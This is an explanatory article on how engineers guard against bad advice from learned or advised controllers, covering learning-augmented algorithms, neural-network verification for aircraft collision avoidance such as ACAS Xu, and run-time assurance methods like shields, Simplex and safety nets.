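The team in the rent-or-buy problem can buy on any day, whatever it did before. Mistakes are harder to correct in physical systems, because earlier actions determine where the system is, how fast it is moving and what it can still do. If an adviser has sent a car towards a wall at full speed, switching to a better adviser one metre before the wall will not prevent the crash.

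Electricity bills show a mild version of this problem. Large customers often pay for the energy they use and also for their highest demand in the billing period. Bibbens, Lechowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading*, study a customer who has to buy a fixed amount by a deadline. The customer pays

Σ pₜxₜ + C × max xₜ

where pₜ is the price in period t, xₜ is the amount bought and C is the peak charge.

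Suppose a factory needs one unit within four hours, the price is $4 for the first two hours, and C is $8. The adviser recommends buying half a unit in each of these two hours, which costs $4 for the energy and $4 for the peak. If the price then rises to $20, this is the best possible plan. If the price instead falls to zero, the factory would have paid only the $4 for the peak by waiting, but it has already bought the energy and set its peak.

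Whether the advice is right or wrong, the factory sees the same prices and advice until it's too late. It must buy early to do well if the advice is right, but those purchases cost it money if the advice is wrong. Bibbens and colleagues use this argument to prove a limit on the trade-off that holds for every possible algorithm.

They also show that simply mixing the advice with a cautious plan works badly here, because the mixture always takes on a fixed share of the advice's peak. In its more cautious settings, their algorithm follows the advice only while the cost of doing so stays within a budget.

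The researchers tested their algorithms on electricity prices from four US regions, mostly from 2020 to 2024. Each test covered 96 periods of 15 minutes, and the advice came from prices published the day before. With this advice, the learning-augmented algorithms came within about 20% of the lowest possible cost on average.

The theoretical guarantee is far weaker. With the values of C and T in these tests and a high level of trust, the proven limit is 384 times the lowest possible cost. No algorithm that is perfect with correct advice could guarantee a limit below 16 times. Both limits also assume that prices stay below a known maximum, which the researchers set at the 99th percentile, so about one price in a hundred was above it. The measured 20% is a much better guide to an ordinary day, while the theoretical limits cover days that may not appear in the data.

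### Why switching advisers can be dangerous

A system can switch to another controller when one performs badly. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (Nakamura, Ito and Ishii, 2026) points out that frequent switching can make the system unstable even if every controller is stable on its own. A stable controller may let the system move further from its target before bringing it back. If each switch comes while the system is still moving away, the deviations can add up.

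Suppose that, under any one controller, the deviation after t steps is at most 4 × 0.8ᵗ times its starting size, apart from new disturbances. After one step, it may be 3.2 times as large. If the system switches controllers at every step, the bound allows the deviation to grow by that factor each time. If the system keeps the same controller for seven steps, the deviation shrinks to at most 0.84 times its starting size, apart from new disturbances.

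Nakamura and colleagues therefore require a minimum time between controller switches. After each step, their algorithm works out what disturbance occurred and calculates what every other controller would have cost under it. It then favors the controllers with the lowest total cost so far, while switching as rarely as it can.

Waiting also has a drawback, because the system in the example has to keep a poorly performing controller for up to seven steps after a switch. A longer wait makes the guarantee tighter. The proven limit on how far steady disturbances can push the system is more than four times lower with a wait of 14 steps than with a wait of 7. The method also works only if every controller is stable to begin with, so a learned controller would have to be shown to be stable before joining the list.

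### Learning how far to trust a forecast

A controller can gradually change how much weight it gives to one adviser instead of switching between advisers. *Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) does this in *model predictive control* (MPC), where the controller uses a forecast to plan several steps ahead, carries out only the first action and then plans again.

Li's controller plans with a mixture of the forecast and a default assumption:

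λ × forecast + (1 − λ) × default

Here λ = 1 means full trust, the opposite of the convention in the rent-or-buy problem. If the forecast is a wind of 8 metres per second, the default is no wind and λ is 0.25, the controller plans for 2 metres per second. A fixed λ may leave the system unstable, so the controller adjusts it during operation. After comparing a forecast with what happened, it calculates whether more or less trust would have made the mixture of forecast and default more accurate, and moves λ slightly in that direction.

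The proven limit on the extra cost depends mainly on the quantity

P × N / (P + N)

where P is the total squared error of the forecasts and N is that of the default. Later errors within each forecast count for less. Suppose N is 9. If the forecasts are perfect, the quantity is 0. If P is 1, it is 0.9, and if P is 900, it is 8.9. Very bad forecasts therefore lead to roughly the same limit as the default alone. The full limit also includes terms for the short planning horizon and for the time it takes to learn.

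Li tested the controller on a simulated robot that followed a curved path for 200 steps. The forecasts were perfect except in the middle third of the run, when Li added large errors to them in two of every five steps. An ordinary MPC controller, which always relied fully on the forecasts, became unstable. Li's controller reduced its reliance on them almost to zero during that middle third and had the lowest total cost of the four controllers in the test.

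These errors were large and kept recurring, which made them easy to learn from. A single bad forecast is harder to deal with. In this test, the controller planned five steps ahead and could evaluate a forecast only after all five steps, when it had already acted on the forecast.

### A battery that wears out

Operators of large batteries face a decision that lasts for years. Each time they charge and discharge a battery, they can earn money, but they also wear it out. Umenberger and Rasmussen (2026), in *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization*, put a price μ on each unit of wear. Every day, the algorithm chooses the plan with the highest value of

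revenue − μ × wear

Suppose one plan earns 100 and causes 2 units of wear, while another earns 70 and causes 1 unit. If we subtract μ = 20 for each unit of wear, the first plan is better, with a net value of 60 against 50. If μ is 40, the second is better, at 30 against 20. The right value of μ depends on electricity prices years from now, so the adviser can only estimate it.

With advice, the algorithm stays as close as possible to its own cautious estimate of μ. It moves towards the adviser's estimate only as far as it must to earn at least 1/(1 + ε) of what it would have earned by always following the advice, or 91% if ε is 0.1. This guarantee is useful when the advice is good, but if the advice would have earned only 50 where 174 was possible, the guaranteed amount is only about 45.

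Umenberger and Rasmussen have not yet tested the advised algorithm on real data, but their comparison of three methods without an adviser on invented data shows what a wrong estimate can cost. The best value of μ was about 0.87, and the highest possible revenue was 173.90. An earlier method, whose estimates of μ tend towards about 0.41, wore the battery out too soon and earned 140.19, 19% less than the maximum. The researchers' own method earned 171.08.

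Ignoring forecasts can also be expensive. *Deep reinforcement learning-based joint real-time energy scheduling for green buildings* (2025) reports that removing forecasts from a building's battery scheduling raised operating costs by about 31% in summer and 32% in winter. An operator who ignores every forecast may therefore pay more than one who sometimes follows a bad one.

### A low total cost with a crash in it

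All these guarantees limit a total or average cost, and a system can meet such a limit and still cause an accident. For example, suppose a drone has to follow a line two metres from a wall for 200 steps, and its cost at each step is the square of its distance from the line in metres. The best possible controller is half a metre off at every step, for a total cost of 200 × 0.25 = 50. Another controller does equally well for 199 steps, but on the remaining step it is 2.5 metres off towards the wall and the drone crashes. Its total cost is 49.75 + 6.25 = 56, which is only 12% above the best possible.

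Adding a large penalty for a collision, say 1,000, would raise the second controller's total to 1,056, and a guarantee of at most three times the best cost would then rule it out. But for algorithms that make random choices, the guarantee usually limits only the average cost. If the best cost is 50, the average can be as high as 150, so a drone whose flights normally cost 50 could still crash in 10% of them.

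The penalty also makes the guarantee harder to prove. The proofs by Li and by Nakamura and colleagues assume that the cost changes gradually as the system moves, but a collision penalty appears all at once. Nakamura and colleagues prove that the system stays within some distance of its target, but the wall may be closer than that.

Defenders of the theory can reply that a separate part of the system can enforce the safety constraints at each step, so the cost guarantee doesn't have to. Several of these algorithms already work this way. The battery algorithm considers only plans whose wear fits within the remaining allowance, so wrong advice can reduce revenue but cannot push wear past the limit. In Bibbens and colleagues' algorithm, a separate rule makes the customer buy enough in each period to meet the deadline, whatever the advice.

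This is a good reply when the constraint is a budget for something like wear or purchases, which add up in a known way, so the algorithm can always calculate how much is left. A moving vehicle is harder, because the algorithm must determine in advance from which positions and speeds the vehicle can still avoid an accident. Li assumes that such a set of safe states exists, and that an action that meets the constraints under one possible forecast meets them under all the others. The second assumption fails for a car on a winter road, which may have enough room to brake if the road is dry but not if it is icy.

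Separate enforcement also reduces efficiency when the advice is right. If a gust can push the drone one metre before it reacts, the drone has to stay at least a metre from the wall, even when the adviser correctly predicts calm air. This lengthens its route around every obstacle, and better forecasts can't shorten the route unless the enforcement rule uses them. Similarly, the deadline rule may force the factory to buy at a high price just before a predicted fall.

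A fallback can add less to the total cost if the system needs it only temporarily. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) describes a method that uses a learned controller only after a test has certified it as stabilizing, and a fallback until then. Time in the fallback grows much more slowly than total running time, so the fallback's share of the total cost shrinks. However, the test certifies only stability, and a stable drone can still fly too close to a wall.

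## Can a learned adviser be proved safe before it is used?

A limit on total cost does not rule out a crash. To rule one out before an adviser is used, engineers would have to show that no situation it could face ends in a crash, and there are far too many situations to test them all. Researchers often try such proofs on a set of small neural networks that could replace the lookup tables in ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance logic for uncrewed aircraft. Some researchers have proved networks of this kind safe under restricted conditions, but one attempt at a complete proof found collisions.

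### Forty-five networks in place of a table

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the ACAS Xu tables take up more than 2 GB, which is too much for older aircraft computers. Neural networks trained to imitate the tables need only about 3 MB.

Once a second, the system receives seven quantities: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the *intruder*), the intruder's relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are too close in height. It then issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

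The system has a separate network for each combination of previous advisory and time left. There are five possible previous advisories, and the designers chose nine values for the time, from 0 to 100 seconds, which makes 45 networks. If the previous advisory was "strong right" and five seconds are left, the system runs the network trained for that combination. Each network takes the other five quantities as input and scores each advisory. It has six layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 parameters.

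Compressing an advisory table into neural networks changes some of the advice. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) trained networks for VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system that advises climbs and descents. The networks chose the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time. Many of the differences may be harmless, but a simulation covers only a finite number of encounters, so it can't show that every difference is harmless.

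### Proving a property of one output

Verifying a network means proving that its output has a given property for every input in a given region. One property for ACAS Xu is that the network advises a turn whenever the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The region contains infinitely many combinations of distance, angle and speed, so the proof has to cover whole ranges of values at once.

The neurons in these networks are *ReLUs*. Each one calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Consider a single neuron

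n = max(0, 2x − 1)

where the input x can be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the network's output is y = x − n, and the property to prove is that y never exceeds 0.6.

The sum 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so n lies between 0 and 1. If we combine the ranges of x and n, y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. This is true, but it doesn't prove the property. The upper limit of 1 combines x = 1 with n = 0, which can't happen together. A solver can get a better answer by splitting the problem into two cases:

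- **The neuron is off (x is at most 0.5).** Then n = 0 and y = x, which is at most 0.5.
- **The neuron is on (x is at least 0.5).** Then y = x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x, which is also at most 0.5.

The property therefore holds for every x.

Each neuron that could be on or off doubles the number of cases. With 300 neurons, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Solvers skip most of them, because many neurons stay on or off throughout a small input region, and rough ranges for the neurons' values are often enough to settle a case. But the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network.

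A solver can also split the input region into smaller ones, which tightens the calculated ranges with each split. Halving the range of each of ACAS Xu's five inputs gives 32 regions, and halving them again gives 1,024. This works well for ACAS Xu but not for a network that takes an image with 3,072 numbers, where halving every range once gives 2³⁰⁷² regions.

A tool that uses only rough ranges may fail to prove a property that is true. Its proofs are still reliable, but a failed proof doesn't mean the network is wrong.

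### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Julian and Kochenderfer call properties of a single output "sanity checks". A series of advisories that each pass such checks can still end in a collision, because every advisory turns the aircraft and so changes the network's next input. For example, a network that alternated every second between advising a strong left turn and a strong right turn would satisfy the rule that it must advise a turn when an intruder is ahead, but the aircraft would fly almost straight at the intruder.

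A *closed-loop* proof includes the motion of both aircraft. It has to show that no encounter starting from a permitted state leads to a near mid-air collision. For ACAS Xu, a near mid-air collision means that the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and are too close in height at the same time.

Clavière and colleagues give another reason to analyse the whole loop. Aviation engineers normally divide a system's safety requirements among its components, then check each component against its own specification. But a neural network's specification is usually just a set of examples, which doesn't define what the network should do for other inputs. A requirement for the whole system, such as "the aircraft must not collide", is much easier to state than the correct advisory for every possible input.

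### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove the 45 networks safe over their full operating range. They made three assumptions that favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed.

The researchers first added a step that rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network runs. The network can then receive only a finite number of inputs, so they can find out what it advises by running it on each one, without reasoning about its neurons.

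Next, they divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 small groups according to position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft were changing relative height. For each group, a program calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It ran the networks on those earlier states and kept only the states where the networks issued the advisory that led to the collision. It then repeated this process, going back one second at a time. If no earlier states remained, the collisions in that group couldn't happen. If the program reached a point where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (about ten nautical miles) apart, outside the system's range, it had found a complete path to a collision.

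Such a path might exist only because of the rounding. Bak and Tran therefore replayed it with the original networks and no rounding. If the replay produced no collision, they made the grid finer and searched again. They proved that this process eventually either shows the rounded system to be safe or finds a collision in the original one.

It usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one case, the uncrewed aircraft is flying at about 68 knots, and an intruder at the same height is approaching from behind at about 650 knots. The uncrewed aircraft has already cleared the intruder's path, and if both kept flying straight, they would pass more than 4,000 feet apart. But the system advises the uncrewed aircraft to turn right and keeps it turning for 54 seconds, through almost 90 degrees, until the two are 254 feet apart.

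In another case, the direction to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values mean directly behind the aircraft, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. The advisory switches from weak left to strong right, and the aircraft collide seconds later. Bak and Tran consider the jump in the input a likely cause.

These collisions are rare. Bak and Tran found an average of about 17 per 1.5 million random encounters at equal height, or one in 88,000. A system can therefore prevent many more collisions than it causes and still fail a proof that allows none. Simulation also missed some kinds of collision. In 150 million random encounters at equal height, the uncrewed aircraft never collided at more than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 882.

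The networks in this analysis imitate an early prototype of ACAS Xu, so the result doesn't show that the fielded system is unsafe. Bak and Tran didn't run the same encounters with the lookup tables, so the fault could lie in the compression, the original logic or the limited range at which the system starts to act.

### Proofs that succeeded

The successful closed-loop proofs cover much narrower conditions. HorizontalCAS, in the table below, is Julian and Kochenderfer's simplified version of the turning logic. Speeds are in feet per second, with the protected aircraft's speed listed first.

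| System | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu prototype (Clavière and colleagues) | Speeds 700 and 600, equal height | Safe from 90.3% of starting states |
| ACAS Xu prototype with rounding (Bak and Tran) | Protected aircraft at 1,000 to 1,200 | Safe |
| HorizontalCAS (Julian and Kochenderfer) | Speeds 200 and 185, exact turn rates | Safe |
| VerticalCAS (Julian and Kochenderfer) | Intruder in level flight, limited variation in pilots' responses | Safe |

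Clavière and colleagues worked forwards from the moment the aircraft detects the intruder, 8,000 feet away. They divided the starting states into 198,764 small regions and calculated, for each one, a range that was certain to contain every later position. The analysis took about 12 days and proved 90.3% of the starting states safe. The other 9.7% may also be safe, because the calculated ranges include positions that the aircraft would never reach. The proof succeeded least often, about 75% of the time, when the intruder approached from ahead and to one side. Engineers could use this result to choose new training data.

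For HorizontalCAS, the proof guaranteed a separation of at least 1,046 feet if both aircraft turned exactly as expected. If the turn rates varied slightly, the proof failed. Julian and Kochenderfer then lowered the penalty for alerts and trained new networks, which they could prove safe when turn rates varied by up to 0.2 degrees per second. However, the new networks were less efficient because they interrupted flights more often.

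These successes are consistent with the collisions Bak and Tran found, because safety depends heavily on speed. At HorizontalCAS's two fixed speeds, their method proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute, as long as the inputs were rounded. But when they lowered the protected aircraft's minimum speed from 1,000 to 950 feet per second, collisions reappeared, including one at 964 feet per second that occurred without rounding.

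The proofs with rounding apply only to a system that also rounds its inputs in flight. That may be a reasonable design, since Bak and Tran expect rounding to make the advice only slightly worse. Rounding would also make the networks behave like a large lookup table while using less memory.

### A probability instead of a yes or no

A proof that collisions are impossible fails if even one extremely unlikely sequence of movements leads to a collision. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) instead calculated an upper limit on the probability of a collision. They modelled encounters with VerticalCAS as a Markov decision process in which both aircraft accelerate partly at random. In the model, the pilot responds to an advisory a second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time.

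The method divides the possible states into small cells and uses a verification tool to list every advisory the network could give in each one. It then works backwards from the moment of possible collision and always assumes the worst. A cell's limit is

the highest value, over all advisories possible in the cell, of Σ pᵢ × wᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and wᵢ is the highest limit among the cells that this outcome could lead to.

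Suppose an advisory to climb leads to a moderate climb with probability 0.5, a stronger climb with probability 0.3 and a descent with probability 0.2. If the worst cells that these outcomes could reach have limits of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.30, the sum weighted by these probabilities is 0.010 + 0.003 + 0.060 = 0.073. If the network might also advise a descent somewhere in the same cell, and the sum for that advisory is 0.12, the cell's limit is 0.12, the larger of the two sums.

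These worst-case assumptions add up. In a smaller test with the intruder descending at a fixed rate, the first upper limit on the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.0, which guarantees nothing. The researchers reduced it to 0.027 by dividing the most dangerous cells more finely. For the full model, they proved that the probability is below 0.0605 from any state 40 seconds before the aircraft get close horizontally. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores.

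The 6% limit applies to the worst starting state, not to ordinary flights, and the true probability is probably lower. The guarantee also depends on the random model, which draws the intruder's acceleration anew every second from three equally likely values. Ten seconds of steady upward acceleration therefore has a probability of only about 1 in 59,000 in the model. A real pilot who starts to climb is much more likely to continue than the model assumes.

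### Larger networks, narrower questions

Researchers now try to verify much larger networks, and they compare their tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered in 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks thirteen tools. The ACAS Xu networks are still among the test problems, with 186 separate questions about single outputs.

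| Test problem | Parameters per network | Inputs | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | Stability of a learned flight controller |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Single advisories |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Image classification |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | About 150,000 | Image classification |

VGGNet-16 is about 10,000 times as large as one ACAS Xu network, but the question about it is much narrower. A tool only has to determine whether limited changes to the pixels of one particular image could change the label the network gives it. The table also lists the sizes of networks that the tools attempt to verify, and the tools often run out of time on hard problems. Ladner and colleagues still describe the verification of neural networks as an open problem.

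In the flight controller problem, a proof about one step can cover a whole flight. Its developers trained a second function, V, that measures how far a small quadrotor is from its target state. If a tool proves that V falls at every step from every state in a region, the quadrotor can't drift away, however long it flies. For example, if V = x² and each step halves the distance x, V falls to a quarter of its value each time. This method requires somebody to find a suitable V first. The test problem also uses a small neural network to approximate the quadrotor's physics, so how well a proof applies to the real quadrotor depends on how accurate that approximation is.

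The tools can make mistakes too. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of each calculation, so a network can behave differently in practice than it does in the analysis when an input is very close to the boundary of a property. In 2026, the organizers tightened their rules for checking reported violations because the old rules could have led them to accept both a proof and a counterexample for the same problem.

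The choice of tool matters for the same reason. Vibecheck, the tool in second place, was built over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. LeanPlan's proofs also came from a language model, but a small, separate program checked each one. An aircraft manufacturer would probably want a similar independent check on a verification tool's answers.

### What a proof leaves out

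A closed-loop proof applies to the real aircraft only if the aircraft stays within the proof's assumptions. Julian and Kochenderfer relaxed several of these assumptions to find out which ones mattered.

The first proof attempt with sensor errors allowed for errors of up to 5% of the distance to the intruder. Analysing the HorizontalCAS networks took about a hundred times longer than it had without sensor errors, and the proof failed. In many cells, the networks could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, so the analysis couldn't rule out that the advice would keep alternating between the two until the aircraft collided.

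The proof for VerticalCAS also failed with a pilot delay of three seconds. Suppose the intruder is slightly higher and the system advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb. The aircraft rises past the intruder, and the system switches its advice to a climb just as the pilot begins to descend. The proof worked again after a rule was added to stop the system from reversing its advice more than once.

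The behaviour of the other aircraft is harder to deal with. Julian and Kochenderfer couldn't prove HorizontalCAS safe when both aircraft flew at the same speed. If an intruder is faster and its pilot is trying to collide, no advice can guarantee an escape. Every proof therefore has to assume limits on what the intruder will do, and these proofs also cover only one intruder at a time.

Finally, the definition of safety may be wrong. Bak and Tran's program checks for a collision only once per second. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, close 2,400 feet between checks, so they could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone undetected. Clavière and colleagues' method also covers the time between advisories. But an adviser that keeps an aircraft turning whenever anything is in range would pass even a perfect collision check, though the aircraft might never reach its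 destination.

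## What can catch bad advice while the system is running?

A proof completed before use applies only under its assumptions. Engineers therefore also check advice while the system is running, usually with a safety checker and a fallback like the rover's. They call this *run-time assurance*.

The checker doesn't depend on what produces the proposals, so the same design can supervise a neural network or a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

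### Always keeping a way out

A checker that tests only whether the system is safe at this moment acts too late, because a fast car close to a wall may already be unable to stop. The checker therefore accepts an action only if, after that action and any allowed disturbance, the fallback can still keep the system safe. At each step, it does the following:

1. It takes the present state and the proposed action.
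2. It calculates every state the system could be in at the next check, given disturbances within stated limits, such as gusts up to a certain strength.
3. It tests whether the fallback could take over in each of those states and keep the system safe from then on.
4. If the fallback passes in all of them, the system carries out the proposal. Otherwise, the fallback starts immediately.

If the fallback works in the first state, it works at every later step. An accepted action can lead only to states where the fallback still works. After a rejection, the fallback starts from a state that the previous check covered. This argument holds however bad the proposals are, so nobody has to repeat the proof when the adviser changes. But it requires a correct model, a checker that runs on time and a fallback that performs as expected.

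The fallback may have to keep the system safe indefinitely, but a simulation can't run forever. Engineers therefore simulate the fallback only until the system reaches a state where it can safely remain. For example, a car can stop, an aeroplane can circle, and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit.

### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its fallback is emergency braking, which takes 0.5 seconds to start and then slows the car at 5 m/s². The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m before braking starts and 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m while braking, so it needs 50 m to stop.

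The next check comes 0.2 seconds later. If the car keeps its speed until then, it travels 4 m and still needs 50 m to stop, so the checker can accept this proposal only if the obstacle is at least 54 m away. The table gives the same calculation for two other proposals, assuming the car follows gentle commands without delay.

| Proposal for the next 0.2 s | Distance needed | At 70 m | At 53 m | At 51 m |
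|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up at 2 m/s² | 55.9 m | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Keep the same speed | 54.0 m | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Slow down at 2 m/s² | 52.2 m | Accept | Accept | Reject |

At 51 m, the checker rejects even the proposal to slow down, because gentle braking would use up distance that emergency braking needs. The fallback starts at once and the car stops one metre short of the obstacle. If the checker had accepted any of these proposals and started the fallback at the next check, the car would have hit the obstacle.

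### Shields, switches and plan checks

A shield, a switch to a trusted controller and a check on a whole plan all apply this idea, but they differ in when they intervene and what they replace.

| Method | When it checks | After a rejection | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | Before each action | Blocks or replaces the action | Needs a simplified model of the surroundings |
| Simplex | In every control cycle | Hands control to the fallback | Can intervene abruptly or too early |
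| Plan check | Before the plan starts | Planner proposes another plan | Conditions can change after the check |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds a shield to a program that learns by trial and error. The shield can come before the learner and give it a list of safe actions, or come after it and correct only the unsafe actions. Both designs protect the system during and after training.

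To build a shield, a program solves a game between the system and its surroundings. The surroundings always make the worst possible move, and the system wins if it never enters an unsafe state. Suppose a water tank must always hold at least 1 litre. Users may draw up to 2 litres a minute. The pump adds nothing in the first minute after it starts, then 3 litres a minute.

If the tank holds 4 litres and the pump stays off for another minute, the level could fall to 2 litres, and starting the pump then would be too late to stop it falling to 0. The shield therefore removes "leave the pump off" from the list whenever the tank holds less than 5 litres. This guarantee depends on the model of the users. If they can actually draw 3 litres a minute, the tank may still run too low.

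The Simplex architecture temporarily replaces the whole controller rather than a single action. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a version for autonomous vehicles that calculates all the positions a vehicle could reach. If these include an obstacle or overlap with the positions another vehicle could reach, a safety controller takes over.

Simplex normally requires engineers to prove the fallback safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with checks during operation. The fallback controller keeps proposing escape manoeuvres, and the system stores the latest one that passed its check. If the controller later fails to find a safe manoeuvre, the system can still carry out the stored one. The fallback can therefore be a neural network too.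 In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions among groups of F-16s despite occasionally giving unsafe commands.

A *safety filter* intervenes more gently than a switch, by using the permitted action closest to the proposed one. For the car at 53 m, it could replace "keep the same speed" with braking at about 1.1 m/s², the mildest braking that passes the check. Designers usually tighten the limit gradually as the system approaches the edge of the safe region, so that braking starts earlier and builds up smoothly.

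A check on a whole plan, such as the rover's clearance check, can reject a bad route before the vehicle starts on it. It can also find problems that appear only over the whole plan, such as a battery that would run out before the vehicle gets home. But the result can go out of date if, for example, a person steps onto the route a minute later.

These methods can be combined. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a design for uncrewed aircraft with four layers of checks. The innermost layer keeps the aircraft stable, the next checks the commands that steer it towards its waypoints, the third checks the waypoints themselves, and the outermost checks how the mission planner assigns tasks.

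### What caution costs

If cars that are 5 m long travel at 20 m/s and keep a gap equal to their 50 m stopping distance, each car takes up 55 m of road. One lane then carries 20 × 3,600 / 55, or about 1,300 cars an hour. With an extra margin of 20 m, each car takes up 75 m and the lane carries 960 cars an hour, 27% fewer.

Suppose half of that margin covers errors in the measured distance, and the other half covers a damp road on which the brakes achieve only 4 m/s². Better information can then recover some of the lost traffic:

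| What the checker allows for | Gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Distance error of 10 m, braking at 4 m/s² | 70 m | 960 |
| Distance error of 2 m, braking at 4 m/s² | 62 m | 1,070 |
| Distance error of 2 m, braking at 5 m/s² | 52 m | 1,260 |
| As above, and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² at most | 27 m | 2,250 |

The first improvement comes from a better distance sensor, and the second from a reliable measurement of the road's grip. The largest comes from a better model of the car ahead. The first three rows allow for that car stopping instantly, but if it brakes at 8 m/s² it travels another 25 m, so the car behind needs a gap 25 m shorter.

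Computation also limits how precise a checker can be. Engineers can calculate a safe region in advance and store it, which makes each check fast. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that fixed regions of a simple shape tend to be too cautious for systems with complicated dynamics. For the car, a crude fixed rule might require the 105 m gap needed at 30 m/s, even when the car is slower. At 20 m/s, the lane would then carry only about 650 cars an hour.

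Simulating the fallback during operation avoids some of this waste, because the calculation can use the current speed and surroundings. But it takes more computing time, and predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach.

Too much caution can also make a system less safe, because people may turn the checker off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably get the system turned off. The developers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot.

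In a 1995 study of what pilots would accept, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The developers concluded that the system wouldn't bother pilots if it acted less than 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. For low flying, pilots can select a mode with smaller margins, which gives them less protection.

### A table of the network's mistakes

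*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of run-time check for collision avoidance. A *safety net* combines a neural network with a table of the inputs for which the network gives the wrong advisory, along with the correct advisory for each. It doesn't predict whether a fallback could still save the aircraft.

The researchers built safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the simplified systems that Julian and Kochenderfer had tried to prove safe. They trained networks on the original lookup tables, tested them on every point in those tables, and stored the original advisory for each point the networks got wrong. In operation, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and looks for it among the stored points. If it finds a match, it uses the stored advisory, and otherwise it uses the network's.

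| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the table of mistakes | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The table of mistakes therefore overrides the network at 0.35% of grid points in the horizontal system (roughly 7,500) and 2.23% in the vertical one (roughly 810,000). These percentages don't measure how often the table would override the network in flight, because aircraft spend more time in some situations than in others and the grid points are closer together where the aircraft are close to each other.

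Of the network designs compared, the best had three to five hidden layers with about 50 to 100 neurons each. Training a network only to pick the best advisory, rather than to reproduce the scores of all of them, also helped. For VerticalCAS, this typically shrank the table of mistakes at least tenfold when the networks were small. Because the table corrects every mistake on the grid, a worse network gives the same advice there but needs a larger table, which takes up more memory.

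Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X would need and the 512 MB of memory in some current flight computers. The comparison with ACAS X makes the safety nets look better than it should, because HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS are much smaller systems than ACAS X. A plain table with one byte per grid point would give exactly the same advisories and need only about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and about 35 MiB for the vertical one.

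As built, both safety nets take up more memory than a plain table. The researchers estimate that more compact storage would reduce the vertical net to about 20 MiB. Their tests show the construction gives correct answers on the grid, but are weak evidence that it saves memory.

Speed is unlikely to be a problem, even though an aircraft computer would be slower than a desktop. An advisory took less than 0.06 milliseconds on a desktop, and the real system updates only once per second.

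The guarantee covers only the grid points. At long range, these are up to 8,000 feet apart, and the horizontal system's angles are 9 degrees apart, so quite different encounters can receive the same advisory. The original systems interpolate between points instead of rounding. An earlier safety net had a stronger guarantee because its developers checked whole regions of inputs, but only for one pair of speeds and one moment in the encounter.

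HorizontalCAS also assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range of conditions would take about 1.2 billion grid points, compared with 53,792 for each of their horizontal networks. The method can't work for a network that takes camera images as input, because nobody could list every possible image with its correct answer. If the original table gives dangerous advice, the safety net reproduces it exactly.

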